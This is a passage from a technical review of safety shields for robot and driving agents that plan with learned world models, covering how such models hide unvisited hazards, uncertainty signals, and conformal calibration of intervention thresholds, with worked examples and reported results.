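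The members still underestimate the danger if the car really needs 8 metres. They could also agree by chance if their random parts were similar, which is one reason to use many members. Raising $\alpha$ makes them disagree more about ice, but the size of the disagreement then depends on the designer's choice of $\alpha$. Data from dry roads cannot show which value matches how far the car will slide.

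## How a latent world model can make an unvisited hazard look safe

The experiments in the previous section mostly compared predicted joint angles and speeds with measured ones. When an agent works from camera images, its shield doesn't have these quantities, so it checks latent states instead. Each check passes through an encoder, a transition model, often an ensemble that measures disagreement, and a violation predictor, all trained on the same log of experience. If a hazard is missing from that log, an early stage can therefore lose it and pass the later stages a state that looks ordinary.

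### The teleporting car

Seo and colleagues simulate a car that drives at constant speed and can only steer left, steer right or go straight. It must avoid a grey circle and a purple rectangle. The world model learns from images and steering commands, but the car never enters the rectangle in the training data. When the researchers run the model forward on commands that take the car into the rectangle, the imagined car vanishes from the rectangle and reappears in a safe part of the map.

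In the simulation, the car travels at 1 metre per second and takes an action every 0.05 seconds, so it moves 5 centimetres per step. Suppose it is 20 centimetres from the rectangle and heading straight for it, and a shield checks the next 15 steps. The real car reaches the edge at step 4 and is inside from step 5 on. The imagined car also reaches the edge at step 4, but at step 5 it is somewhere else, outside the rectangle, and it drives on safely until step 15.

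### From missing data to a permitted action

The agent has driven around the rectangle many times but never into it, because a cautious controller or an earlier shield kept it out. The log therefore has no data from inside the rectangle, and this gap later misleads the shield. In another of the car experiments, 1,000 of the 1,050 training trajectories came from a controller that avoids unsafe states, and only the 50 random ones could contain failures.

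The transition model fills that gap. It learns only from the codes of states the agent has visited, so it is never trained to produce the code of a car inside the rectangle. At the edge it has to extrapolate, and Seo and colleagues point out that its predictions in such cases resemble latent states from the training data.

The encoder can make a similar mistake before the model predicts anything. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) studies where a large world model trained on 200 simulated control tasks goes wrong. Given a maze absent from its training data, such a model can reconstruct the image with the agent and the goal in the right places but with the walls of a different maze. A shield that used this encoding would check the agent's path against the wrong walls. The paper also describes errors like the car's in longer rollouts, such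 as the ball in the video game Pong jumping back into play after a player has scored.

From step 5 on, the ensemble's members receive the code of a car on open ground, a situation with plenty of data, so their predictions agree. Those predictions are correct for a car in that position, but the real car is in the rectangle. The members receive unfamiliar input only at the edge, where they may or may not disagree.

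A detector needs to examine the action as well as the state. Seo and colleagues trained filters on 1,000 safe trajectories that never entered the forbidden region, using several ways of detecting unfamiliar predictions. One was a density model, which estimates how common an input is in the training data. The filter recognised 56% of the unsafe states as unsafe when the density model used only the latent state, and 87% when it used the state and the action together. Driving near the edge and turning left are each common in the data, but turning left at the edge may be rare, even if the predicted outcome looks ordinary.

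The violation predictor learns from labelled states in the same log. In the example, it receives the code of a car on open ground and correctly labels it safe. A better transition model might not help, because the predictor has no labelled example from inside the rectangle. If the log contains no violations, a predictor that outputs "safe" for every input fits it perfectly.

So the shield finds no violation in any rollout. With the settings Goodall and Belardinelli used for Atari games, an action needs at least 507 safe rollouts out of 512 to pass, and this one has 512.

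The same errors can make a hazard look safe even when the log contains it. In their block-pulling task, Seo and colleagues also tested a latent filter that had learned from failed attempts but used no uncertainty estimate. It overrode about 7% of actions, and the task failed in 30% of trials, compared with 41% without a filter. They attribute this to the filter overestimating the safety of unfamiliar actions.

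### Imagined rollouts that return to familiar states

The teleporting car is only one example. Berger and colleagues tested whether RSSMs do this more generally and whether ensemble disagreement reveals it. They trained two kinds of RSSM, one with continuous codes and one with the discrete codes of later Dreamer versions, on four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and making three different robots run or hop. They trained each combination five times, for a million environment steps per run, and measured how much their five extra latent predictors disagreed at each step.

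They then generated 50-step rollouts with the trained policy from 1,000 random starting states per run. Some were ordinary imagined rollouts. In others, which they call posterior-informed, the model predicts one step at a time, and the encoder corrects the latent state with a real image before the next prediction. To compare error with disagreement, they chose the ten states with the lowest disagreement in each run as familiar starting points and the ten with the highest as unfamiliar ones.

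To see where the rollouts went, Berger and colleagues projected the latent states from the best run on each task onto two dimensions and drew the typical direction of movement at each point. Rollouts from unfamiliar states bent towards the paths that dominated the model's dynamics, an effect they call an attractor. On a similar running robot, an ensemble that predicts measured joint angles and speeds instead made unstable predictions from unfamiliar states, and its members disagreed strongly. The projection leaves out most of the latent space, and Berger and colleagues call this analysis qualitative and treat its results as observations, not definitive findings.

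They measured error more directly by training a decoder to recover the robot's body position from the latent state, running the same actions in the simulator, and recording the average distance between predicted and true positions at each step. When real images corrected the model, the error stayed low from familiar states, and from unfamiliar states it started high and then fell. In imagined rollouts the error grew from both kinds of starting point, but the disagreement did not grow with it. From familiar states, disagreement stayed low for all 50 steps. From unfamiliar states, it started high and quickly dropped to the same low level, while the error kept growing. The results were similar for both kinds of RSSM.

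The paper presents these results as curves, each averaged over 500 rollouts, and gives no correlation coefficient, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its strength. The decoder adds some error, but the low error in the corrected rollouts suggests that its contribution is small. The choice of starting points matters more. Because the researchers picked the unfamiliar states for their extreme disagreement, we would expect some of the later fall in disagreement anyway. This selection also excludes the states most dangerous for a shield, where the five networks agreed on a wrong prediction from the start.

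Because of this result, it matters which steps of the rollout a shield checks. Suppose the disagreement in a 15-step rollout is 6 at the first step, 3 at the second and 1 at each of the remaining 13, and the limit is 2. The average is about 1.5, so a shield that averages over the rollout allows the action, as does one that checks only the last state. A shield that uses the highest value blocks it.

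Berger and colleagues also compared the predicted reward with the reward the simulator gave for the same actions. The predictions were accurate when real images corrected the model, but imagined rollouts systematically overestimated the reward. In these tasks, the agent earns reward continuously for doing well, and the rollouts seem to drift toward regions where it does well, which raises the predicted reward. By the same reasoning, the drift would lower the predicted risk wherever the well-learned regions are the safe ones, which is likely if a shield has kept the agent in them. The experiments did not include safety rules, so this effect on predicted risk remains an inference.

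They suspect that the cause lies in how RSSMs learn their latent space, and that better uncertainty estimates alone will not remove it.

### Disagreement under unfamiliar actions

A shield has to judge actions that the agent has rarely or never taken, and ensemble disagreement may be least useful for those. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, measured this with five models of a simulated running robot. The models share a frozen vision network, and each learns to predict that network's output for later frames, whereas an RSSM learns its own code for images. The rank correlation between the models' disagreement and their prediction error was 0.678 when the actions came from a policy trained for the task, but 0.027, indistinguishable from zero, when the actions were random.

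In a follow-up, Vakalis separately moved the starting situation and the actions away from the training data, and the correlation weakened as either moved further away. The predictions also drifted towards the training data, as in the RSSM experiments, but they did not pass the full test for an attractor, which Vakalis had set in advance.

An obvious fix is to add a measure of distance from the training data. For these five models, an equal mix of disagreement and distance ranked errors slightly better than disagreement alone. Vakalis then applied the same mix to two other kinds of world model. TD-MPC2 learns its latent space partly from rewards, and LeWorldModel learns from video without rewards. The table gives the rank correlation of each signal with prediction error.

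| World model | Disagreement alone | Distance alone | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 0.776 | 0.521 | 0.756 |
| LeWorldModel | 0.417 | 0.140 | 0.388 |

The mix did slightly worse than disagreement alone in both cases, so a correction tuned on one kind of model may not work on another.

Vakalis also found errors that a check of the current state would miss. Three LeWorldModel checkpoints encoded the robot's current speed fairly well. Vakalis then varied the actions and compared the real change in speed after five steps with the change each model predicted, using $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that predicts no effect. The three checkpoints scored between −6.33 and −3.36, far worse than assuming that the actions changed nothing. The five models from the first experiment predicted almost no effect and scored between −0.005 and 0.064. A shield built on these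 five models would predict nearly the same speed whether the robot braked or accelerated.

These results come from two simulated robots and five-step predictions, and Vakalis did not test a shield. But they suggest that disagreement measured along the agent's usual behaviour is a poor guide to how disagreement will perform when the agent proposes something new.

### How a policy finds the model's errors

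A Dreamer agent learns its policy from imagined rollouts, so training reinforces whatever actions the model predicts will go well. Suppose the car's goal lies behind the rectangle. If the model wrongly moves the imagined car from the rectangle to a spot near the goal, the route through the rectangle looks like a short cut, and the policy learns to take it. If the model wrongly moves the car further away, the policy learns to avoid that route. Training therefore steers the agent toward errors that make a route look better than it is, so even errors in rarely used parts of the model can matter.

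The effect can be large even if the model is accurate on average. Suppose 100 routes each carry a 30% risk of a crash, and the shield's model predicts this risk correctly for 95 of them but predicts almost none for the other five. If an agent proposes one of these routes at random, the shield allows it 5% of the time, so the crash risk is 1.5% per trip. If training favours routes the shield allows, the agent ends up proposing one of the five every time, and the risk rises to 30%.

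Some of the overestimated reward in the RSSM experiments may have the same cause, since the rollouts followed a policy trained inside the same model. If 100 plans are each worth 10, and the model's estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be about 12.5.

Backup policies can exploit model errors too. In approximate model-based shielding, they also learn from imagined rollouts. The latent filters of Seo and colleagues give each state the value of the action the model predicts to be safest. Beside the rectangle, that action may be to drive into it, because the imagined car then reappears far from any hazard. The backup policy would then propose the action that the shield exists to prevent. In the block-pulling task, the filter without an uncertainty estimate did propose unfamiliar, unsafe actions like this. A check that simulates the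 backup policy, as *RECREG* does, would inherit the error.

Liu, Peng and colleagues argue in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* that a world model's errors can perpetuate themselves. The errors mislead exploration, so the agent collects less useful data, the model stays wrong in the places that matter, and the policy keeps learning from wrong rollouts. They do not measure this cycle directly, but Lu and colleagues found evidence for its last step in tests where policies exploited model errors.

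Real experience can break the cycle. If the shield lets the car into the rectangle, the crash enters the log, and the next round of training includes it. This correction requires at least one violation, and it can't happen if the model is frozen after training.

### Uncertainty inside the transition model

One reply is to stop deriving uncertainty from predictions and make the transition model record how much experience supports each one. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, do this for models with discrete codes. In DreamerV3, a code consists of 32 variables with 32 possible values each, and the transition model assigns a probability to every value. It always blends in 1% of a uniform distribution so that no value becomes impossible. Their method, LucidWM, lets that share vary. It turns the network's outputs into non-negative amounts of evidence $e_i$, one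 for each of the $K$ values, and computes

$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{K} e_i, \qquad u = \frac{W}{W+S}, \qquad p_i = (1-u)\,\frac{e_i}{S} + \frac{u}{K},$$

where $W$ is a constant, set to 2 for DreamerV3. The share $u$, which they call doubt, is 1 without any evidence and falls as evidence accumulates. If the agent has tried an action eight times in some state, with outcomes that fell six times into one class, twice into another and never into a third, then $S = 8$ and the doubt is 0.2. The fixed 1% of a standard model amounts to assuming 198 observations for every transition, including those the agent has never tried.

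As with evidential networks, fitting the data does not determine $S$, because many values of $S$ give the same prediction. LucidWM therefore adds a training penalty that pulls the evidence towards zero, so that only transitions in the log can keep it higher. Wen and colleagues prove that, with this penalty and a separate table entry for every state–action pair, the doubt is 1 for any untried transition and never much lower than the number of observations justifies. The proof does not cover neural networks, which share their weights among all pairs, so for real models they rely on experiments.

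LucidWM also carries doubt forward, which matters if rollouts drift back to familiar states. It multiplies the trust at each step (roughly one minus the doubt) into a running product. In the paper's example, the doubt is 0.40 at steps 3 and 4 and 0.01 at every other step. The running trust falls to 0.61 and then to 0.37, and it stays at 0.37 even though the later steps all look familiar. A rollout in which the car teleports would also keep its low trust, as long as the doubt rose at the jump.

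To test this doubt, the researchers trained agents in a maze with one sealed room and then opened the door. The table shows how well each signal separated images of the new room from images of the rest of the maze. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and a score below 0.5 means the signal rated the new room as more familiar than the rest of the maze. The latent ensemble has five members.

| World model | LucidWM | Latent ensemble | Entropy of the prediction |
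|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| R2-Dreamer | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| EMERALD | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| OC-STORM | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.75 |

The new room had familiar walls in a new arrangement, so each image looked ordinary. On the two recurrent models, DreamerV3 and R2-Dreamer, the ensemble rated the room as more familiar than the rest. The ensemble did much better on EMERALD, a transformer model, so the failure is not universal.

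In this test the agent is already looking at the room, but a shield must warn before the agent acts, so the researchers also replaced the actions in imagined rollouts with random ones. With DreamerV3, LucidWM's uncertainty rose by 30% to 133% on four tasks, while the ensemble's disagreement changed by at most 9%. The ensemble's weak response fits the near-zero correlation that Vakalis found under random actions, though on OC-STORM the ensemble's disagreement more than quadrupled in one task.

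LucidWM's doubt crossed its alarm level before each of 20 consecutive falls of a simulated running robot, typically four steps ahead, while the entropy of the same predictions gave no warning of any of them. In Crafter, a survival game, choosing actions by trust reduced deaths from 4.08 to 3.80 per 1,000 steps, about 7%. In altered mazes, the agent turned back when its doubt stayed high for three frames, and 143 of 145 of these interventions happened inside a changed room. That rule resembles a shield with a hard limit on uncertainty. However, none of the experiments combined the doubt with a violation predictor and a backup policy, and a warning four steps ahead prevents a fall only if the robot can still recover in that time.

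### Testing whether a predicted state is plausible

Other researchers leave the model unchanged and look for signs that a particular prediction is wrong. Hansen and Wang propose three signals that need no labels or extra training. The first is how much the predicted latent state changes when it is decoded into an image and encoded again. The second is how much the prediction shifts as the model refines it from noise over several passes. The third is how much the results differ when that process starts from different random noise. They divide each signal by the amount of motion in the scene, because fast scenes raise all three.

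On 9,000 held-out sequences, each signal's rank correlation with the quality of the model's rollouts was about 0.80 in absolute value. But the sequences came from the 200 training tasks, so the result does not cover a hazard that is missing from the data. The teleporting car might also go undetected, because the code of a car on open ground can be decoded and re-encoded without trouble. Samples from a single model sometimes vary little because its predictions are confidently wrong.

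Hansen and Wang attribute these errors mainly to a shortage of data and use the signals to decide what to collect. On ten new tasks, a planner using the pretrained model scored 0.276 on average. Fine-tuning on 50 trajectories per task selected by the re-encoding signal raised the score to 0.325. Fine-tuning on data from expert policies gave 0.362, while data from random actions gave only 0.228. The main experiments include no safety test, and collecting data where the model fails can mean entering the hazard, which a shield is meant to prevent.

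*MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) checks each predicted state against the state before it. It trains a network to remove noise added to real next states, given the current state. For a new prediction, the network computes a correction for each patch of the image, pointing towards a plausible next state. A large total correction flags the prediction as wrong, the corrections to individual patches locate the error, and applying them should reduce it. This could catch the teleporting car, because a jump across the map is implausible even if the destination looks ordinary.

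On two simple navigation tasks, the network gave a randomly chosen bad prediction a higher score than a good one 80% of the time on Wall and 69% of the time on PointMaze. A prediction counted as bad if its error was above the median, so the test does not measure how well the method finds rare, severe errors. Applying the correction once reduced the error by 6.4% on Wall and 3.0% on PointMaze.

The method assumes that wrong predictions look implausible, so it cannot detect a wrong prediction of a state that the agent could have reached with a different action, such as a car turning away from the rectangle when the command was to drive on. A separate network, trained to test whether the action matched the predicted change, did no better than chance. Correction could also make a shield less safe, because it moves predictions towards transitions like those in the log and might turn an accurate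 prediction of an unprecedented crash into one of ordinary driving. Alrasheed and colleagues did not test a controller or measure safety.

### Filtering the rollouts that train the policy

Liu and colleagues try to stop the policy from learning from wrong rollouts. They train five small networks alongside DreamerV3 to predict the encoder's output for the next image, and use the variance of the predictions as the uncertainty. An imagined step counts as risky if its uncertainty is more than two standard deviations above the running average for that depth in the rollout. The method discards a rollout if at least a quarter of its steps are risky. It also gives the agent a bonus for reaching uncertain states, so that the model gets data from them.

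The quarter rule could miss a teleport. If uncertainty jumps at two of 15 steps and then returns to normal, only 13% of the steps are risky, so the policy still learns from the rollout. But Liu and colleagues found that uncertainty rose with depth on all four of their benchmarks, while it stayed flat or fell in Berger and colleagues' RSSM experiments. The bonus may explain the difference, because it trains the policy to steer imagined rollouts towards uncertain states.

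The tests included a simulated highway drive that measured collisions, with results from five training runs. The new agent earned an average reward of 476 per episode, against 375 for DreamerV3, and drove 502 metres instead of 391. But its crash intensity was 25% worse, at 3,064 against 2,449. If crash intensity adds up over an episode, it comes to about 6.1 per metre for the new agent and 6.3 for DreamerV3, so the car drove further but not noticeably more safely. The bonus for visiting uncertain states may have contributed to the crashes, and the method doesn't check individual actions while the car is driving.

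## Choosing the uncertainty threshold with held-out data

An ensemble's disagreement can rank predictions well and still have the wrong scale, so designers need held-out data with known outcomes to set the limit above which the shield disregards a prediction, whatever risk it gives. The same data can correct the predicted probability of a violation, which the shield compares with the tolerated risk $\Delta$. The corrected probability helps where the agent has already met violations, but the disagreement limit has to protect the agent where it has met none.

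### Correcting the predicted probability

Malik and colleagues described the basic correction in 2019. After each round of experience, they train the dynamics model on part of the agent's data and use the rest to fit a small second model, the recalibrator, which adjusts the predicted probabilities to match how often the outcomes occurred. Suppose a car's real stopping distance stays below the model's 95% limit in only 80% of the held-out cases. The recalibrator then maps a predicted 95% to 80%, so the planner has to use the model's limit for a higher level, perhaps 99.9%, to get one that holds 95% of the time. The agent plans with the corrected model, collects more data and repeats the process. Checking the result requires another set of unseen data, because the recalibrator can overfit too.

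On a simulated running robot, the corrected model reached the best published performance with half the data that Chua and colleagues' method needed. The experiment measured reward, not safety.

The recalibrator receives only the model's predicted probability, so it applies the same correction to every state with the same prediction. In the example of the car that has hardly ever driven on ice, suppose the model predicts a crash risk of 0.2% for each of 1,000 held-out approaches to a junction. On 900 of them the road was dry and the car never crashed, and on the other 100 it was icy and the car crashed 20 times. The overall crash rate is 2%, so the recalibrator changes 0.2% to 2% everywhere. The corrected model is calibrated, but a shield with $\Delta = 0.05$ still lets the car drive onto the ice, where the real crash risk is 20%.

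Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, calibrate safety predictions for vehicles that steer directly from camera images. A world model forecasts the next images, and a separate evaluator estimates the probability that the vehicle will stay safe. The evaluator's estimates become unreliable as the forecasts drift away from the real images it was trained on, so the researchers keep adapting it to the forecasts without new labels. A conformal step, of the kind described below, then gives the probabilities statistical bounds.

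The experiments used a simulated racing car, a simulated cart with a pole, and small physical race cars. Over long horizons, forecasting and then judging the forecast's safety worked better than predicting safety directly from past images. Calibrated probabilities were easier to predict than yes-or-no answers. Unlike a shield, the method does not override the controller, so it does not change the situations it has to judge.

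### How conformal prediction sets a limit

Conformal prediction uses a count instead of the fitted correction. Suppose designers have 100 held-out trajectories and score each one, with higher scores where the model did worse. They want a limit that a new trajectory's score will exceed at most 10% of the time.

The 90th smallest score looks like the natural choice, but it is slightly too low. If the new trajectory comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined ranking. Its chance of scoring no higher than the 90th smallest is 90/101, or 89.1%. For the 91st smallest the chance is 91/101, or 90.1%, so that score becomes the limit. In general, for $N$ trajectories and an error rate $\alpha$, the limit is the score with rank

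$$\lceil (1-\alpha)(N+1) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With fewer than nine trajectories, the rank for a 10% error rate is higher than the number of scores, so no finite limit carries the guarantee.

The argument assumes that the trajectories are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 101 is equally likely, but it assumes nothing about the model or the shape of its errors. Independent runs of the same robot under the same policy are exchangeable. Researchers usually give a whole trajectory a single score because the steps within one run depend on earlier steps and so are not exchangeable.

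### Calibrating on recorded failures

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, used this count to set a shield's limit on predicted violation probability. In their experiment, a robot arm tilts an opaque bottle, either empty or full of rice, and must not spill any rice. The world model simulates each planned movement, and the shield blocks the movement if the highest predicted spill probability reaches the limit. They tested one world model that receives only camera images and another that also receives touch-sensor readings from the gripper.

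The camera-only model was overconfident. In 50 trials where the robot spilled rice, the model gave more than half of the spilling movements a spill probability below 20%. The model with touch gave one spilling movement a probability that low.

The researchers then used 50 recorded spills as calibration data and set the tolerated rate of missed spills at 12%. The rank is $\lceil 0.88 \times 51 \rceil = 45$, so at least 45 of the recorded spills must have predicted probabilities at or above the limit. The limit is therefore the sixth-lowest of the model's 50 predicted probabilities, which was 0.02 for the camera-only model and 0.24 for the model with touch.

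In 50 new trials with a full bottle, each shield let the robot spill 14% of the time, which is consistent with the 12% target given so few trials. With an empty bottle, where pouring was harmless, the shield with touch allowed it in 60% of trials and the camera-only shield in 18%. The camera-only shield therefore hardly distinguished dangerous pours from harmless ones. A shield that blocked 88% of all pours at random would meet the same guarantee. Calibration kept the rate of missed spills near the target, but a shield's usefulness still depended on how well its model could tell a full bottle from an empty one.

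This guarantee bounds missed hazards, which matters most for a shield, but it requires recorded failures. Collecting fifty spills of rice does little harm, but collecting fifty collisions could do a great deal. The guarantee also covers only failures like the recorded ones.

A well-chosen threshold cannot fix a poor backup policy either. In another of their experiments, the arm holds a pan of wax on a hotplate and must lift it before the wax overheats. A filter trained on colour images tended to intervene early enough, but its backup policy left the pan on the hotplate in 17 of 20 trials, because colour images show little about temperature. The researchers then trained the world model to reproduce infrared images as well, still with only colour images as input. With that model, the backup policy lifted the pan in all 20 trials.

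*JEPA-Shield* (2026) also treats useful visual prediction and reliable constraint checking as separate requirements. It places conformal tubes around a latent world model's predicted motion to allow for prediction error, and a separate shield with a backup decides which proposed actions to keep.

### UNISafe step by step

Seo and colleagues calibrate the limit on disagreement for their filter, UNISafe. They can't collect labelled examples of situations that the data lack, so they use familiar trajectories alone and look for disagreement values that are rare among them. The method works as follows:

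1. Hold back some trajectories from the data that trains the world model. At every step of each one, measure the ensemble's disagreement $u$ as the Jensen–Rényi divergence between the members' predictions.
2. Give each trajectory a score that at most 5% of its steps exceed, which is roughly the 95th percentile of its disagreement.
3. Take the conformal quantile of these scores as the limit $u_{\max}$. With 100 trajectories and a 10% error rate, this is the 91st smallest score. For the block-pulling task, the researchers used 100 trajectories and a 5% error rate, which gives the 96th.
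4. Treat every step above the limit as a failure, in the same way as a collision or a dropped block.
5. Compute a safety value for each latent state, which measures how close to failure the robot will come even if it acts as safely as it can.
6. At run time, allow the proposed action if it leads to a state with a safety value above a small margin. Otherwise use the backup policy, which picks the action with the highest safety value.

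Scoring each trajectory by its highest disagreement would bound the false alarms at every step, but the scores would then depend on a few noisy steps, which would raise the limit. The researchers found that a limit set this way missed too many unfamiliar transitions.

For step 4, UNISafe starts from a learned margin $\ell(z)$, which is negative when the latent state $z$ shows a known failure. It combines this margin with the distance to the disagreement limit,

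$$\tilde{\ell} = \min\{\ell(z),\; \kappa\,(u_{\max} - u)\},$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive constant. The result is negative if the state is a known failure or if the members disagreed too much about the transition into it. Leaving out a discount factor that stabilises training, the safety value is then

$$V(z) = \min\{\tilde{\ell},\; \max_a V(z')\},$$

where $z'$ is the state that the model predicts after action $a$. UNISafe learns the value and the backup policy by reinforcement learning on imagined rollouts.

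Suppose the car's current margin is 0.5. Steering left leads to a state with value 0.3, steering right to one with value 0.1, and driving straight to one with value −0.2, because the members disagree too much about what happens there. The filter blocks driving straight and allows the other two, and the backup policy would steer left. The current state's value is 0.3. If all three actions led to negative values, the current state's value would also be negative, and the filter would already have blocked the action that led to it. A hard limit on disagreement alone would take effect only at the last step.

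### Results on the car, the blocks and the tower

The simulated car has known dynamics, so Seo and colleagues could compare the filter's classifications with the exact answer. In the experiment without unsafe training data, the filter with the calibrated limit correctly classified 93% of the safe states and 95% of the unsafe ones, a balanced accuracy of 0.94.

They then varied the limit to see how much the calibration mattered. Raising it by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe states the filter recognised from 95% to 43%. Lowering it by 0.3 cut the share of safe states it recognised from 93% to 85%. The divergence can reach 2.3 with the ten ensemble members they used here, so 0.3 is a fairly small error, but raising the limit by that much made the filter miss most unsafe states.

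In another experiment, the car had to avoid a circle. The researchers combined 1,000 expert trajectories, which avoided all unsafe states, with different numbers of random trajectories, some of which ended in the circle. The table gives the balanced accuracy of UNISafe and of the same filter without the disagreement limit.

| Random trajectories in the data | Without the limit | UNISafe |
|---|---|---|
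| 0 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 500 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Without any random trajectories in the data, the filter that ignored uncertainty did no better than chance. With 500 of them, the uncertainty limit made no difference, because the model had learned what the hazard looked like. With 50 random trajectories in the data, each filter's backup policy also drove the car from 181 difficult starting points, where it was heading for the circle. UNISafe kept the car safe in 82% of these runs, compared with 63% without the limit.

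The next table gives the failure rates, the success rates and the share of actions that each filter overrode in the block-pulling task. The task policy here was trained by reinforcement learning. The cruder measure in the last row is the variance of the members' mean predictions.

| Filter | Failed | Unfinished | Succeeded | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 1% | 58% | 0% |
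| Ignores uncertainty | 30% | 1% | 68% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 20% | 8% | 72% | 38% |
| UNISafe with cruder measure | 18% | 28% | 54% | 51% |

UNISafe halved the failures and still raised the success rate, whereas the cruder measure had a lower success rate than no filter at all.

The balance was less favourable with other policies. Seo and colleagues repeated the test with a policy that imitates 200 safe demonstrations. UNISafe cut its failures from 44% to 15%, but 28% of the tasks remained unfinished. The filter that ignored uncertainty raised the failures to 51%, probably because its backup policy treated unfamiliar actions as safe.

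They also compared the filter with a penalty on uncertainty during training. A policy trained on a fixed log with this penalty failed in 63% of trials, and in 95% when the blocks varied in size, weight and friction. Putting UNISafe in front of that policy reduced the failure rates to 26% and 36%, respectively. This supports checking individual actions instead of relying on a penalty alone.

The last test used a real robot arm playing Jenga, a game in which players pull blocks from a wooden tower without toppling it. The training data contained 720 trajectories, including 90 failures, and the researchers set the limit with 30 held-out trajectories and a 10% error rate. They then replayed the actions of 50 recorded attempts in which the tower had collapsed. The tower collapsed in 8% of the replays with UNISafe and in 82% with the filter that ignored uncertainty, even though that filter had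 a stricter safety margin.

This is a large difference on real hardware, but every replayed attempt was one the filter should stop, so the test does not measure how often the filter blocks good moves. When a person controlled the arm, the filter allowed careful tilting and pulling and stepped in when the movements became erratic, but the researchers report no numbers for this. The tower's arrangement also stayed the same throughout, apart from small shifts in the blocks.

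### What the guarantee bounds

With the settings for the block task, UNISafe's conformal method guarantees that in at least 95% of new trajectories like the training data, at most 5% of steps exceed the uncertainty threshold. This bounds false alarms but not the share of hazards that stay below the threshold, because the calibration data contain no unfamiliar hazards.

The guarantee would hold exactly even if a programmer replaced the ensemble's disagreement with a random number at every step. The same procedure would find a limit that about 5% of the numbers exceed, but the detector would miss about 95% of all hazards. Only the experiments show that disagreement does better, and they cover only the hazards the researchers chose.

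Seo and colleagues write that the filter can reliably classify any transition above the limit as out-of-distribution, since such values are rare in familiar data, but this does not follow from the guarantee. Suppose 1% of 10,000 transitions are unfamiliar and 5% of the familiar ones exceed the limit. The filter then flags 495 familiar transitions and at most 100 unfamiliar ones, so at least 83% of its alarms are false. The share of false alarms depends on how often the agent meets unfamiliar situations, which cannot be learned from calibration.

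The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets the researchers might have collected. For the Jenga robot, the limit was the 28th smallest of 30 scores. With so few scores, there is about a one-in-twenty chance that the limit is low enough for more than 19% of familiar trajectories to exceed it, although the nominal rate is 10%. With the 500 trajectories the researchers used for the car, the real rate is much more likely to be close to the nominal one.

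Finally, the bound applies only to the disagreement signal, not to the whole filter. The filter also intervenes when the safety value is low, and reinforcement learning only approximates that value. In the block task, UNISafe overrode 38% of actions, far more than the 5% a reader might expect from the calibration settings, though many of those interventions may have been justified because the task policy failed often.

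Seo and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and call for assurances about the complete system. They add that a prediction can be wrong even where disagreement is low, and that the filter reduces the expected violation without accounting for unlucky outcomes in a random environment. The method also assumes that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state. If it doesn't, they propose that the robot stop and ask for human help when even the backup action exceeds the disagreement limit. In the Jenga setup, the filter kept working when the target block changed colour, and it stopped the robot when the scene differed more from the training images.

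### Interventions change the data

Exchangeability requires new trajectories to come from the same process as the calibration data. A shield breaks this condition whenever it replaces an action, because the agent then reaches states it would not have reached without the shield. The calibrated limit affects which states the agent reaches, because it determines how often the shield intervenes.

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, show how this can go wrong. They trained five safety values, similar to UNISafe's, for a simulated car that overtakes another while a third approaches. Because a learned safety value can overestimate what the backup policy achieves, they ran the backup policy from 10,000 held-out states, recorded how much each prediction exceeded the actual result, and took a conformal quantile of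 the differences. The filter subtracts this quantile from the predicted value before deciding whether to intervene.

Crashes did not become steadily rarer as the error rate $\alpha$ fell, even though a lower $\alpha$ gives a larger correction and earlier interventions. At $\alpha = 0.06$, the filter with the largest correction, 2.37, had a 22% violation rate, while the filter with the smallest, 0.87, had 2%. Without a filter, the rate was 46%.

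Tabbara and colleagues attribute part of this to the change in data. The backup policy had trained mostly on takeovers close to danger, and a large correction makes it take over much earlier, in unfamiliar states. But the filter with the largest correction also has the least accurate safety value, so poor training may explain some of its crashes. Each rate comes from only 50 trials.

Combining the five filters reduced the influence of the bad one. The combined filter allowed an action if at least one of the five still rated it safe after the correction, and otherwise followed the backup policy of the filter with the highest corrected value. Its violation rate was 4%, compared with an average of 8% for the five filters and 2% for the best of them.

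To deal with the changed data, they test the finished system again. They fix the filter, run it from fresh starting states and count the violations. Because these runs come from the deployed system, the statistics apply to it. Two violations in 50 runs, for example, would support 95% confidence that the real rate is below about 12%. With no violations in 1,000 runs, the bound would be about 0.3%. The bound covers violations by the whole system, whatever their cause, but any change to the agent's policy, the filter or the range of starting states requires a new test. An agent that is still learning would therefore need repeated testing, because its policy keeps changing.

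### Reweighting the calibration data

Another remedy is to adjust the old calibration data to the new policy. Mittal and Gupta (2026) tested this in *Calibrated for Which Policy?* on a world model that predicts features of camera images for a physical robot arm. They used 192 recorded transitions and shifted the mix from small movements towards large ones, for which the model's errors tend to be larger. The model and the robot's physics stayed the same. The table shows how often nominal 90% intervals contained the real outcome. The size of the shift is the total variation distance between the old and new mixes.

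| Size of the shift | Ordinary coverage | Coverage after reweighting | Effective number of calibration examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.2% | 90.3% | 500 |
| 25% | 81.6% | 90.6% | 366 |
| 46% | 69.0% | 91.8% | 175 |
| 64% | 55.0% | 90.9% | 73 |

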